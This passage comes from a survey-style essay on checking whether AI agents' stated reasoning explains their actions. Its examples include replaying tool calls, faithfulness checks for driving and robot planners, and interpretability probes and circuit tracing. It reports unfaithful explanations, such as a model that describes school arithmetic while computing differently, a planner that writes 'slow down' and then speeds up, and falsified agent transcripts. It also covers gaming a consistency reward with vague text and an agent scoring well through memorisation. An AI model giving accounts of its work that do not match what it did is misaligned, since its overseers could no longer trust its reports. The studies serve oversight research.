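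They also told the models that someone might have edited the structure, and instructed them to trust it over the original input. With the strongest version of this instruction, the share of cases in which Qwen-3 8B passed both checks rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking. Training the model to prefer responses that follow the edit raised the grading share to 73% but left the fact-checking share at 29%. Such training may make an agent easier to correct, but it can't show whether the original agent's reasoning explained its past decisions, because the retrained model is a different agent.

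### Replaying tool calls

Editing the agent's reasoning shows how the agent reacts to different words, but not whether the events in its trace took place. Tool calls are easier to check because each has a definite argument and a recorded result. If the trace contains a look-up of the claims policy, the company can repeat the request on the same version of the document and compare the results. A mismatch would reveal a false record, like those investigators of the Hugging Face attack found in some agents' transcripts.

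The company can also rerun the agent with the logged tool results instead of live tools. Everything outside the agent then stays the same between runs, and the company can alter one result at a time. For example, it could edit the claims policy the agent receives to pay up to €200 for wear as well as for transit damage. If the agent still refuses the claim, writing that "the company pays nothing for wear", the rule it cites did not determine its decision. Tool results come from outside the model, so an altered one is less likely to look like a slip in the agent's own reasoning, though the agent may still question an implausible one.

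If the final decision is a tool call, its argument shows which information the agent passed on. If the company has edited the note to "transit damage" but the agent calls the payment program with "wear", the company can see that the agent has overridden the edit without interpreting its prose. If the payment program is deterministic, the company can also run it separately to confirm that a €300 case with transit damage always leads to a payment of €200. That part of the explanation is then exact and doesn't require repeated sampling.

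Replay has practical limits. After a change, the agent may make a call that isn't in the log, such as asking the customer for a second photo, and the company needs a live tool or a simulator to answer it. The company also has to ensure that a replayed payment doesn't send real money. Replaying the call at step 1 would confirm that the agent received the photo but would not explain why the agent misread it.

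## Agents that reason about images and move

The suitcase agent's note and its refusal are both text, so an employee can compare them by reading. A robot or a self-driving car takes in images and outputs continuous movements, and only the reasoning in between is in words. Developers train some vision-language-action models to write this reasoning before moving because doing so tends to improve performance and gives people a plan to read and correct. The plan is a useful record only if it matches both what the camera shows and what the machine then does.

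### From a camera image to a path

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, study a planner for self-driving cars that writes three pieces of text before it outputs a path. One of their examples is a fallen tree that blocks the road. With invented wording, the planner's output could look like this:

| Stage | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
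| o | The camera image and the car's current motion | A tree lies across the lane |
| z1 | A description of the scene | "A fallen tree blocks our lane. The next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed." |
| z2 | A justification | "The car has to go around the tree, and the dashed line allows it to change lanes." |
| z3 | A manoeuvre, with one label for speed and one for steering | "Gap search, lane change left" |
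| a | The path | 24 points, one for every quarter of a second |

The planner's text may not match the scene or the path it plans. It may describe a tree that isn't there or leave out a cyclist. It may also write that it will slow down and then plan a path on which the car speeds up. The suitcase agent can also misread a photo, but anyone can see whether it refused a claim, while judging whether the 24 points of a planned path amount to "yielding" requires a person to compare the car's speed and position with the road.

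The planner can also look at the image again while it outputs the path. The probability of a text z and a path a is

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

and the o in the last term means that the image can influence the path without passing through the text. The suitcase agent had the same option when it used the photo again at step 4.

Agents that operate computer screens have both gaps too, although a click is a much simpler movement than a path. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) sorts their failures by stage. An agent can misread the screen, or it can choose the right button but click beside it, which a better description of the screen won't fix. It can also plan badly despite seeing everything it needs, or overlook an operation that only appears after another action, such as an entry in a closed menu.

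*PACT* (2026) deals with screen agents that write a correct plan and then do something else. A common training method gives the whole response a single score, so a wrong click also counts against the correct plan before it. Rewarding agreement between plan and action may not solve this, because the agent can earn the reward by changing the plan to justify the wrong click. *PACT* therefore keeps the correct plan and corrects only the action.

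### Better paths without better reasoning

Training usually rewards a driving model for its path. Foutter and colleagues tested whether the model's reasoning improves too, using Alpamayo, a family of driving models from NVIDIA. They compared a version trained on annotated demonstrations with a later version that had also been through reinforcement learning. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator compared the image with both versions' written reasoning and judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers separately recorded which version's path was closer to the expert's, both sideways and along the road.

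Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the later version had the better text. But it often improved when neither text fitted the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the earlier version's text. When the two texts were similar, the later version's accuracy along the road improved about as much whether or not they fitted the scene. The earlier version was more accurate only when the text had changed and both versions were wrong about the scene.

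This makes it risky to infer good reasoning from good driving. The text may still have affected the path, because the later version may have become better at acting on the same sentence. For example, "Slow down for the cyclist" could lead to late braking before the extra training and timely braking after it. Some of the comparisons also rest on few cases, because the 200 scenes are divided among several categories.

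### Two kinds of faithfulness and five checks

Foutter and colleagues distinguish between mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness. A planner is mechanistically faithful if its decision causally depends on its text, which only an intervention can establish. Behavioural faithfulness means that the image, the text and the path are consistent with one another, and an observer can assess it from recorded runs.

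Their mechanistic standard is a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before it:

o → z1 → z2 → z3 → a

p(a, z | o) = p(z1 | o) × p(z2 | z1) × p(z3 | z2) × p(a | z3)

If a tester replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the path must turn right, whatever the image shows. The interventions on written steps described earlier mostly test whether the text has *some* effect. This standard also rules out any influence on the path that bypasses the text.

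Taken literally, the standard is too strict for a working planner. The manoeuvre consists of two labels from short lists, and none of the fewer than 100 possible combinations records where the road bends. A planner given only these labels could not follow a curve, so its path must also depend on the image. The chain is still useful because it divides the reasoning into steps that people or models can check one at a time.

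For behavioural faithfulness, there are five checks:

1. The scene description fits the image (o and z1).
2. The justification fits the scene description (z1 and z2).
3. The manoeuvre fits the justification (z2 and z3).
4. The path fits the manoeuvre (z3 and a).
5. The path fits the justification (z2 and a).

The fifth check catches a planner that justifies stopping, chooses a vaguer manoeuvre and then drives on. If R(u, v) is 1 when stage v fits stage u and 0 when it doesn't, the result for a whole run τ is the product over the set C of checked pairs:

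F(τ) = ∏_{(u,v) ∈ C} R(u, v)

A single failed check therefore makes F equal to 0.

The researchers prove that a mechanistically faithful planner always has F = 1 if the checks are perfect. Each stage comes directly from the one before it, so neighbouring stages should fit. The justification and the path aren't neighbours, but in a faithful chain the justification can affect the path only through the manoeuvre, so the path should fit the justification too. But an unfaithful planner can pass all five checks too. It could work out its path from the image alone and write a matching story, much as a passenger could accurately describe everything the driver did without controlling the car. Passing the checks is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the text to have produced the decision.

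Even the claim that the checks are necessary depends on the proof's assumption that each stage follows sensibly from the last. The suitcase agent's mistaken note could be the entire cause of the refusal and still fail the first check, because it doesn't fit the photo. A planner that always turned right after writing "left" would fail the fourth check, although its text would completely determine its path. A failed check may therefore mean that the agent misread the image or acted wrongly on its text, rather than that the text had no influence.

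### Rewarding a planner for consistency

Checking every run by hand would be far too slow for training, so Foutter and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to do it. They collected 40,000 runs in equal parts from four sources: reference annotations, the planner's own output, runs with one part replaced by a part of another run, and runs into which a language model had inserted a contradiction. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each check as consistent or inconsistent, and Pinocchio, a much smaller model with 4 billion parameters, learned to reproduce these labels. On 250 held-out annotations, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 87%, but it was weaker on the first two checks (81% and 78%) than on the other three (88% to 94%).

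During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward combined the accuracy of its path, the correct output format and Pinocchio's verdicts. Pinocchio contributed the sum

r = Σ_e log P_e(consistent)

over the five checks e. If it gives every check a probability of 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one probability falls to 0.01, the sum drops to about −5.0, so the planner can't make up for one glaring contradiction by doing well elsewhere.

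The researchers trained on scenes from the United States and tested on about 20,000 from Germany. They compared Pinocchio's planner with two others, one rewarded only for its path and the other rewarded when a language model judged its output similar to a reference answer. The table shows the average path error, where lower is better, and the share of runs that passed each check.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Path only | Similarity to reference | Pinocchio |
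|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path error | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |
| 1. Scene fits image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| 2. Justification fits scene | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| 3. Manoeuvre fits justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| 4. Path fits manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| 5. Path fits justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

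The reported gains of 4% and 18% are percentage-point differences between 61.4 and the two figures to its left. On new scenes from the United States, the lead over the reference method was only 2.4 points. Pinocchio clearly improved the match between what the model said and what it did, though its path error was slightly larger than with training on the path alone. The reference method was better at matching what the model said to what it saw, which the researchers attribute to Pinocchio's own weakness on the first two checks.

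They also tried two rewards that aim more directly at making the path depend on the text. The first rewards text that makes the planner more confident in its own path. After training with it, only 25.0% of runs were consistent, fewer than before training. The second rewards the planner for being more confident with its own text than with text that implies a different manoeuvre. With this reward, 43.9% of runs were consistent, about the same as with rewarding the path alone. Neither result suggests that strengthening the text's influence automatically makes the text fit the scene or the path.

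### Who scored the planner

Gemini scored the results in the table, and Pinocchio, which supplied the reward, had learned from Gemini what counts as consistent. The planner was therefore rewarded by an approximation of the model that scored it, and any mistake that Pinocchio and Gemini share would raise its score without making its reasoning more consistent. The reference method had a similar advantage, since Gemini had generated the reference reasoning, so this doesn't necessarily explain Pinocchio's lead. But it does make the absolute percentages less trustworthy.

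Four annotators labelled 100 runs to test Gemini's judgement. Where they had a majority view, Gemini agreed with it in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The runs came from the collection used to train Pinocchio, so they can't show whether Gemini is equally reliable on text from a planner that has learned to score well with Pinocchio.

The scoring instructions raise two further problems. For the second check, Gemini must compare the justification with the image and ignore the scene description, although the main definition compares the two texts. A justification that contradicted the scene description could pass if it fitted the image. A justification passes the fifth check if it is too vague to make any claim about the car's movement, so a planner could raise its score by replacing "brakes to a stop" with "proceeds with care", which is less useful to a reader. Ruling this out would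 require comparing how specific the justifications are before and after training.

### Putting a hazard into the scene

If a planner's reasoning affects its path, a new hazard should change both its text and its path. Foutter and colleagues took 66 of the German scenes and used Gemini to add one hazard to each image, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a vehicle on the wrong side of the road. Gemini then compared each planner's output before and after the edit. A planner succeeded overall only if its text and path were consistent with each other and with the hazard.

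| Planner | Text responds | Path responds | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Similarity to reference | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Path only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

The 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo comes from the last column and amounts to about five scenes compared with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the planners failed on more than 90% of the scenes, although none had seen AI-generated images in training.

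Pinocchio's planner changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes but correctly identified the hazard in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, it changed its path appropriately without correctly describing the hazard in its text, as one would expect if the image influences the path directly. Other planners showed the opposite mismatch in a scene with a cyclist. The planner trained only on paths wrote that it should slow down and then sped up, while Alpamayo wrote that it would yield but steered without braking.

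The planners produced these paths from recorded or edited scenes and nobody drove them, so the tests don't show how small errors would build up on a real drive. The researchers also didn't overwrite the trained planner's text to see whether its path would change to match, the test their definition of mechanistic faithfulness calls for.

### Replacing the text of a simulated robot

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm and writes its reasoning before each short series of movements. All ten tasks take place at the same simulated table, so the image alone doesn't reveal which task the robot should do. The researchers changed the object named in the instruction, for example from the stove to a box of cream cheese. When they left the model's reasoning unaltered, it reasoned about the wrong object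 and the robot mostly failed. In a second condition, they kept the wrong instruction but replaced the model's reasoning each time with what it would have written for the correct instruction.

The correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points and improved it on all ten tasks, so the text did influence the robot's movements. But success remained 38.0 points below the rate with the correct instruction, which means the correct text recovered a little over half of the loss. The researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The wrong instruction probably still influenced the movements directly, which the mechanistic standard forbids. Inserting text from outside may also have disturbed the robot slightly. The researchers checked for this effect on one movement but not on the success rate.

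An employee could use this influence to correct a robot. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zawalski and colleagues in which rewriting a robot's reasoning based on human feedback raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Wrong text can also mislead a robot. The influence varies in strength between models and tasks. In the other sets of tasks that Trinh and colleagues examined, the image shows more of the goal, and changing the text generally had less effect.

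### Checking movements against the plan at run time

Developers can reject movements that don't match a robot's plan instead of training the robot to follow it. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach. The robot's model writes the next subgoal, such as "pick up the soup", and proposes ten series of movements. A simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o compares the first image of the task with the predicted final image and judges whether the subgoal would be met. The robot carries out the first series that passes.

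The method targets mismatches between the robot's written plan and its movements, which were the main problem. On familiar tasks, one version of the robot wrote correct plans every time, and most of its failures came from the movements. For example, it might write "soup" and pick up the cream cheese. With the check, it succeeded on 94% to 97% of familiar tasks, and it did up to 15% better than earlier methods on new combinations of learned skills. When the researchers changed the background and camera angle, success fell to 45%, still over 17% better than the next-best method.

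The check also makes the written plan affect the decision, even if the network that proposed the movements ignored it. If the plan named the butter instead, GPT-4o would favour a different series of movements. However, the check can't correct a bad plan. If the robot misread the scene and planned to pick up the wrong tin, the check would make it more likely to do so.

Wu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, where copies of the simulator could predict the outcome of each movement very accurately. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings, which would make errors. GPT-4o can also misjudge small contacts between the gripper and an object, and if all ten proposals are bad, the method has no good one to choose. Generating and checking the proposals adds delay and cost.

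### Faster reasoning and older text

Delay is already a problem for robots that write out their reasoning. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a delay of about five seconds per step for a simulated robot arm that wrote out its task, plan, subtask, next move and visible objects each time. Much of this text hardly changes. In 1,110 recorded episodes, an average of 92% of the plan stayed the same from one step to the next. The paper's method reuses the previous step's text and generates the new text and the new movement in parallel, which reduced the delay to 2.2 seconds. A second version, which lets the robot move without waiting for the new text, reduced it to 0.7 seconds. The average success rate rose from 70% to 80% with the first version and 78% with the second. On a real robot, the second version was up to 7.5 times as fast as the original method.

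With the faster methods, the robot bases each movement on text from an earlier step, so the text written alongside a movement can't have caused it. A supervisor who matched text to movements by time stamp would often still find a sensible explanation, because most of the text stays the same between steps, but might be misled just after something in the scene changed.

To see whether the movements still depend on the text, Duan and colleagues cut the reasoning short and make the robot act at once. If A is the movement after all N parts of the reasoning and A_i the movement after only the first i parts, their measure of action faithfulness is

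AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

The measure is the sum of the absolute differences between the components of the two movements. For example, the difference between (0.20, 0.10) and (0.05, 0.10) is 0.15. A larger value means that the missing text mattered more. The measure resembles the early-answering test for language models, but it can show a partial change, whereas a multiple-choice answer either changes or stays the same.

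The faster version that waits for its text scored about the same as the original for most parts of the reasoning, and the version that doesn't wait generally scored lower. When the researchers cut the text just before the list of visible objects, the movement changed slightly less in the faster version than in the original, perhaps because the faster version's list was already one step out of date. This comparison tests whether the robot uses the words in the list. Testing whether it uses the part of the image they refer to would require covering the object in the image and seeing whether the movement changes.

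The score was surprisingly low when the robot wrote nothing, meaning that the robot moved much as it did with full reasoning. The researchers attribute this to having built the robot on a model that originally acted without writing. If they are right, the larger changes after a partial text may occur partly because unfinished reasoning disrupts the robot's movement, not only because the robot needs the missing text. The score also doesn't show whether the full text moved the robot in the direction the words describe.

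### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some researchers have concluded that text is the wrong medium for controlling movement. A sentence such as "pick up the soup" applies to many successive movements but doesn't specify any of them exactly. Even a completely faithful sentence of this kind explains the robot's goal better than it explains the angle of the gripper.

Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, replace the text with vectors, lists of numbers that the model never turns into words. Their model produces at most two of these "thoughts" from the image and the instruction, encodes each in 128 numbers, and uses them to generate the next 16 actions. During training, a second copy of the model, whose weights follow the first copy's with a delay, has to predict the correct actions from the same numbers. This discourages the first copy from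 learning an encoding that only it can use.

In simulation, its average success rate was 64.0%, up from 58.0% for π0.5, which it builds on. Most of the gain came from tasks where the researchers moved the objects (26.8% to 39.3%) or changed the goal (24.8% to 37.1%). On two real robots, it raised average success on parts of tasks by 40.4% and 26.3%. It made ten decisions per second on one of them. The fastest version of Fast ECoT made roughly one every 0.7 seconds, though on different hardware. The results for the first robot come from only ten attempts at each of four tasks. The results also don't show that vectors work better than text, because the main comparison is with π0.5, not with the same model trained to write out its reasoning.

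The vectors leave people no record to read, so Wu, Matsushima and Ota plot them in simplified form, with similar internal states close together. In one test, a robot was about to pick up green socks on its left when someone threw them to its right. The plotted path began like those from runs with the socks on the left and ended near those from runs with the socks on the right. In another test, the plot hardly changed while people threw in irrelevant objects, then changed sharply once the green socks appeared.

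Such plots can show when the robot's internal state changed and which earlier runs it resembles. They don't show how the robot identified the object or why it chose one arm over the other, and they are hard to interpret without matching runs for comparison. The training check shows that another copy of the network can use the vectors, but it doesn't test whether a person can. An employee who sees "cream cheese" in a written plan can change it to "soup", but wouldn't know which of the 128 numbers to change.

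## Reading an agent's plans from inside the network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They may contain a plan even if the agent writes nothing down. Several post-hoc methods can find such plans and test whether the agent follows them. The suitcase company could use these methods to investigate whether the agent weighs all the evidence at step 4 or decides to refuse after seeing only the photo, which the trace did not show.

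### Probes and the routes of a Sokoban agent

A linear probe is a small formula that predicts something from activations. The company would record the activations g after step 1 of many past runs, label each run with what the agent eventually did, and fit a list of weights w_k for each outcome k:

l_k = w_k · g

The probe predicts the outcome with the highest score l_k. If it could predict refusals from step 1, the activations at that step would already contain information about the final decision.

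In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) probed an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning helps. The agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game. Each of its network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and carries them over from one move to the next.

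For each square, the probes used these 32 numbers to predict whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction. They also predicted whether the agent would push a box off it, and which way. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predicted directions mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The predictions improved when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, which suggests that the network was still working on its plan.

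To change the plan, the researchers added the probe's own weights to the activations of a square:

g′ = g + w_k

Adding w_k to the activations always raises the probe's score for outcome k, by w_k · w_k, so the test is whether the agent behaves differently. Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a longer one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the longer one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the longer route, and how often it did so when they added random numbers of similar size instead.

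| Layer changed | Longer walk, probe weights | Longer walk, random | Longer push, probe weights | Longer push, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the internal plan therefore changed the behaviour over a whole game. The random numbers also worked surprisingly often, presumably because a strong disturbance along the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it, but their success varied enormously from one set to the next. The evidence is strongest for layer 3, where random changes almost never worked.

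In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of how a Sokoban network builds such routes. The network extends them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route hits an obstacle, negative values travel back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another route can take over.

### Patching and look-ahead in chess

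Activation patching changes a network while it runs, without needing a probe. The researcher runs the network on a clean input and on a slightly altered one, then runs it on the clean input again but overwrites the activations h at one layer ℓ and position i:

h_ℓ,i (clean run) ← h_ℓ,i (altered run)

If this lowers the probability of the original output from p to p′, the size of the effect is

log[p / (1 − p)] − log[p′ / (1 − p′)]

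For the suitcase agent, the altered input could be the same photo with an intact seam. Patching one place at a time would show where the network stores the information about the seam that the refusal depends on.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, patched the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines this network with a search through possible moves, but the researchers left the search out, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network. They used about 22,500 hard puzzles that the network solves, each with a single winning first move. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network stores separate activations for each square. If the network looks ahead, the h4 activations should affect its choice of the knight move,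 even though the rook won't reach h4 until White's next turn.

Across the puzzles, patching the square of the player's second move in a middle layer lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, excluding the square of the first move and the square that differed between the two inputs. A probe also predicted the second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights.

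Damaging the look-ahead clearly changed the network's choice, but Jenner and colleagues did not insert a different plan and check whether the network carried it out, as was done in the Sokoban experiment. They also chose puzzles likely to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary play. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, but that this depends heavily on the position.

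A network can also find the right plan and then not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed Leela's activations from intermediate layers straight into the part of the network that outputs a move, to see which move it would make if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles, but the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers shifted the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change made it solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

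Someone who read only the internal plan in these positions would have predicted the wrong move. Similarly, the suitcase network could have activations that represent a crack and still refuse the claim, because a later layer makes it more likely to refuse expensive claims.

### Features, circuits and the end of a rhyme

On a board, each square is a natural place to look for part of a plan. A language model has no such layout, and a single neuron often serves several unrelated functions. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations h into a longer list of features f, then rebuilds h from them:

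f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU turns negative values into 0. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j f_j

The first term keeps the rebuilt activations close to the originals, and the second keeps most features at zero. A person can name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Adding a multiple of the feature's column of W_d to h steers the network towards that feature. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate, so the features always leave part of h unexplained.

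Circuit tracing connects features into a chain of causes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from October 2024. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to take over the work of the model's neurons. If the model's attention patterns for a given prompt stay fixed, the direct influence of feature s on a later feature t is its activity a_s times the weight of the connection:

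A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

The researchers drew the strongest of these connections as a graph and tested it by changing the features in the original model. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento".

They also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature led the model towards "habit" and changed the words before it. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the matching word in 70% of cases. As in Sokoban, replacing the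 internal plan changed what the model did, although here the plan covered only one line of verse.

A model's circuits can also contradict its own explanation. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features computed an approximate sum, near 92, while another computed the last digit, 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, the method taught in school.

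These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and say their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the satisfying graphs describe a substitute for the model and capture only a small part of what happens inside the original.

Internal features can steer a robot's movements as well as a model's words. Researchers found concepts such as "slow" inside vision-language-action models and used them to change how a robot moved, without retraining the model.

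### Information that the network does not use

A probe can find a plan that has no effect on the output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared probes with patching on rhyming couplets, using three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then patched the line break, replacing its activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did. Those two models kept using the information stored at the rhyming word that ends the first line.

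The main patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for Gemma runs from 48% to 78%, but this uncertainty is far too small to explain the difference between the models. Someone using only probes would have concluded that all three models plan the rhyme at the line break.

A probe might predict the suitcase agent's refusal from its step 1 activations only because they record a worn seam. The agent could still look at the photo again at step 4 and decide then. To find out when it decides, the company could patch the step 1 activations and leave the photo available at later steps. This is the internal counterpart of editing the agent's written note.

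*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning. The model must have an internal representation that helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, they represent "accountant" early enough to write "an" instead of "a", and removing that representation changes the output. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. In contrast, *What's the plan?* (2026) describes planning circuits similar to those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also argues, from tests with misleading hints, that a model that writes reasoning to justify a suggested answer must already be considering that answer before it starts to write.

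I find the evidence for planning convincing in Sokoban agents but patchy in language models, where it depends on the model, the task and the definition of planning.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

Ma and Rui tried to find which of Gemma's attention heads, the components that move information between words, carry the rhyme to the line break. Patching heads one at a time had no measurable effect. Patching the three most likely heads together did almost nothing, but patching five switched the rhyme 46% of the time.

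This redundancy can also give a behaviour several equally good explanations. Suppose the suitcase network has two components that detect wear, and either is enough to cause a refusal. A search for the smallest circuit that still refuses could return either one. A network with four stages and three interchangeable components at each would have 3⁴ = 81 minimal circuits that reproduce the behaviour. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues made the general point that several circuits can fit the same behaviour.

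This matters when the company tries to repair the agent. If it disables the one wear detector shown in its circuit diagram, the agent will keep refusing claims because of the other detector, which the diagram leaves out. The company should therefore test both whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and whether the behaviour stops without it. Gao and colleagues ran both tests on networks they had trained to be readable.

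### Scoring explanations of circuits

Interpreting a circuit takes experts a long time, so researchers have begun giving the job to language-model agents. Someone then has to check the agents' explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component of a known circuit, the agent proposed three to five hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and revised its hypotheses based on the results. It made about 14 tool calls per component. A second model, GPT-5, compared the agent's explanations with those human experts had published for six circuits.

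The agent did fairly well but didn't consistently match the experts. Overall, it did no better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of experimental results and explained them in one go. Either the extra experiments added little, or the test couldn't detect what they added.

Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the scores. According to one published analysis, one attention head attends to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so the researchers checked 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head correctly would lose marks for disagreeing with the experts. An agent can also gain marks without doing any research. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and could infer others from superficial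 cues.

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't require expert answers. It is based on whether components can replace one another, because components with the same function should be interchangeable. This would avoid the problem of faulty published labels, but two components with the same wrong label could presumably still pass. The researchers call the score an initial step.

### The part of an agent's state that lies outside the network

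The chess and rhyming studies each analyse how a network processes a single input. The Sokoban agent is an easier case than most language-model agents because its plan stays in the network from one move to the next. Suppose the suitcase agent saves its note to a file at step 1 and decides the claim in a new session at step 4. The new session has the words "looks like wear" but not the activations that produced them. A perfect description of the circuit at step 4 would show how those words led to a refusal, but not why the agent wrote them.

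Zhu and colleagues point out that current tools do not show which memories an agent wrote, retrieved or ignored, or how outdated memories affect its reasoning. They accept that methods such as sparse autoencoders work for individual components. The results are hard to combine because a heat map covers pixels, attention weights cover words and an execution log covers actions. They have no common scale for deciding whether an agent failed because it misread a photo or because it chose the wrong tool.

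In principle, the company could patch a whole run by inserting activations from a photo of a crack at step 1, letting the agent continue, and seeing whether it still refuses. But a run of 10,000 tokens through a network with 60 layers has 600,000 places to patch, and each attempt means repeating the rest of the run with live or simulated tools. The company would need a good idea of where to look beforehand, perhaps from the trace.

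### The argument for leaving large agents as they are

Poupart and colleagues argue that these methods suit large agents better than redesign does. Many agents already exist, and changing their architecture is often impractical. Developers can apply probes, patching and sparse autoencoders during or after training, without restricting what the network can learn. They might also remove a bias by editing the network directly instead of retraining it. For systems of several agents, they could first study each network separately and then look at what the agents communicate to each other. Redesigned agents may be too rigid to capture behaviour that emerges when agents interact.

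Poupart and colleagues present their proposed applications as speculative and do not compare the two approaches on the same agents. They also warn that post-hoc methods can create illusions of understanding and often produce measures with limited predictive power, so they advise researchers to keep their claims modest. Because there are no known correct explanations to compare against, they call for standard evaluations, including tests on inputs unlike those used in training.

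The claim that these methods scale well also needs qualifying. A probe takes little computing power even in a large network, but it detects only what someone chose to look for. The tracing method used on Claude 3.5 Haiku finds features nobody specified in advance, but Ma and Rui estimate that building the substitute model takes so much computing power that it is effectively a second training run. All of these methods need access to the network's activations, so the suitcase company can't use any of them if it rents its model through an interface that returns only text.

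## Competing standards for a good explanation

The suitcase company could explain a refusal with written rules, a heat map, a counterfactual or the agent's own reasoning. Each does well on some tests and badly on others, and researchers disagree about which tests matter. Some require an explanation to match the mechanism behind the decision. Others want it to help people predict what the agent will do, help them carry out a task, or resemble the explanations people give each other.

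### What each standard is good for

Jacovi and Goldberg put faithfulness first. They argue that people's ratings can't measure it, because someone who doesn't know how a model works can only judge whether the explanation sounds right. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) use heat maps to illustrate this problem in *Unifying VXAI*. If a map highlights an odd part of an image, a viewer can't tell whether the model relied on the wrong part or the map is wrong. If it highlights a sensible part, the viewer will probably trust both, although both may be faulty.

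But the most faithful explanation of a network is a complete description of it, which nobody could use. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite a proposal by Søgaard to treat this as a trade-off. In symbols, the best explanation e of a model m is the one that minimises

D(m, e) + λ|e|

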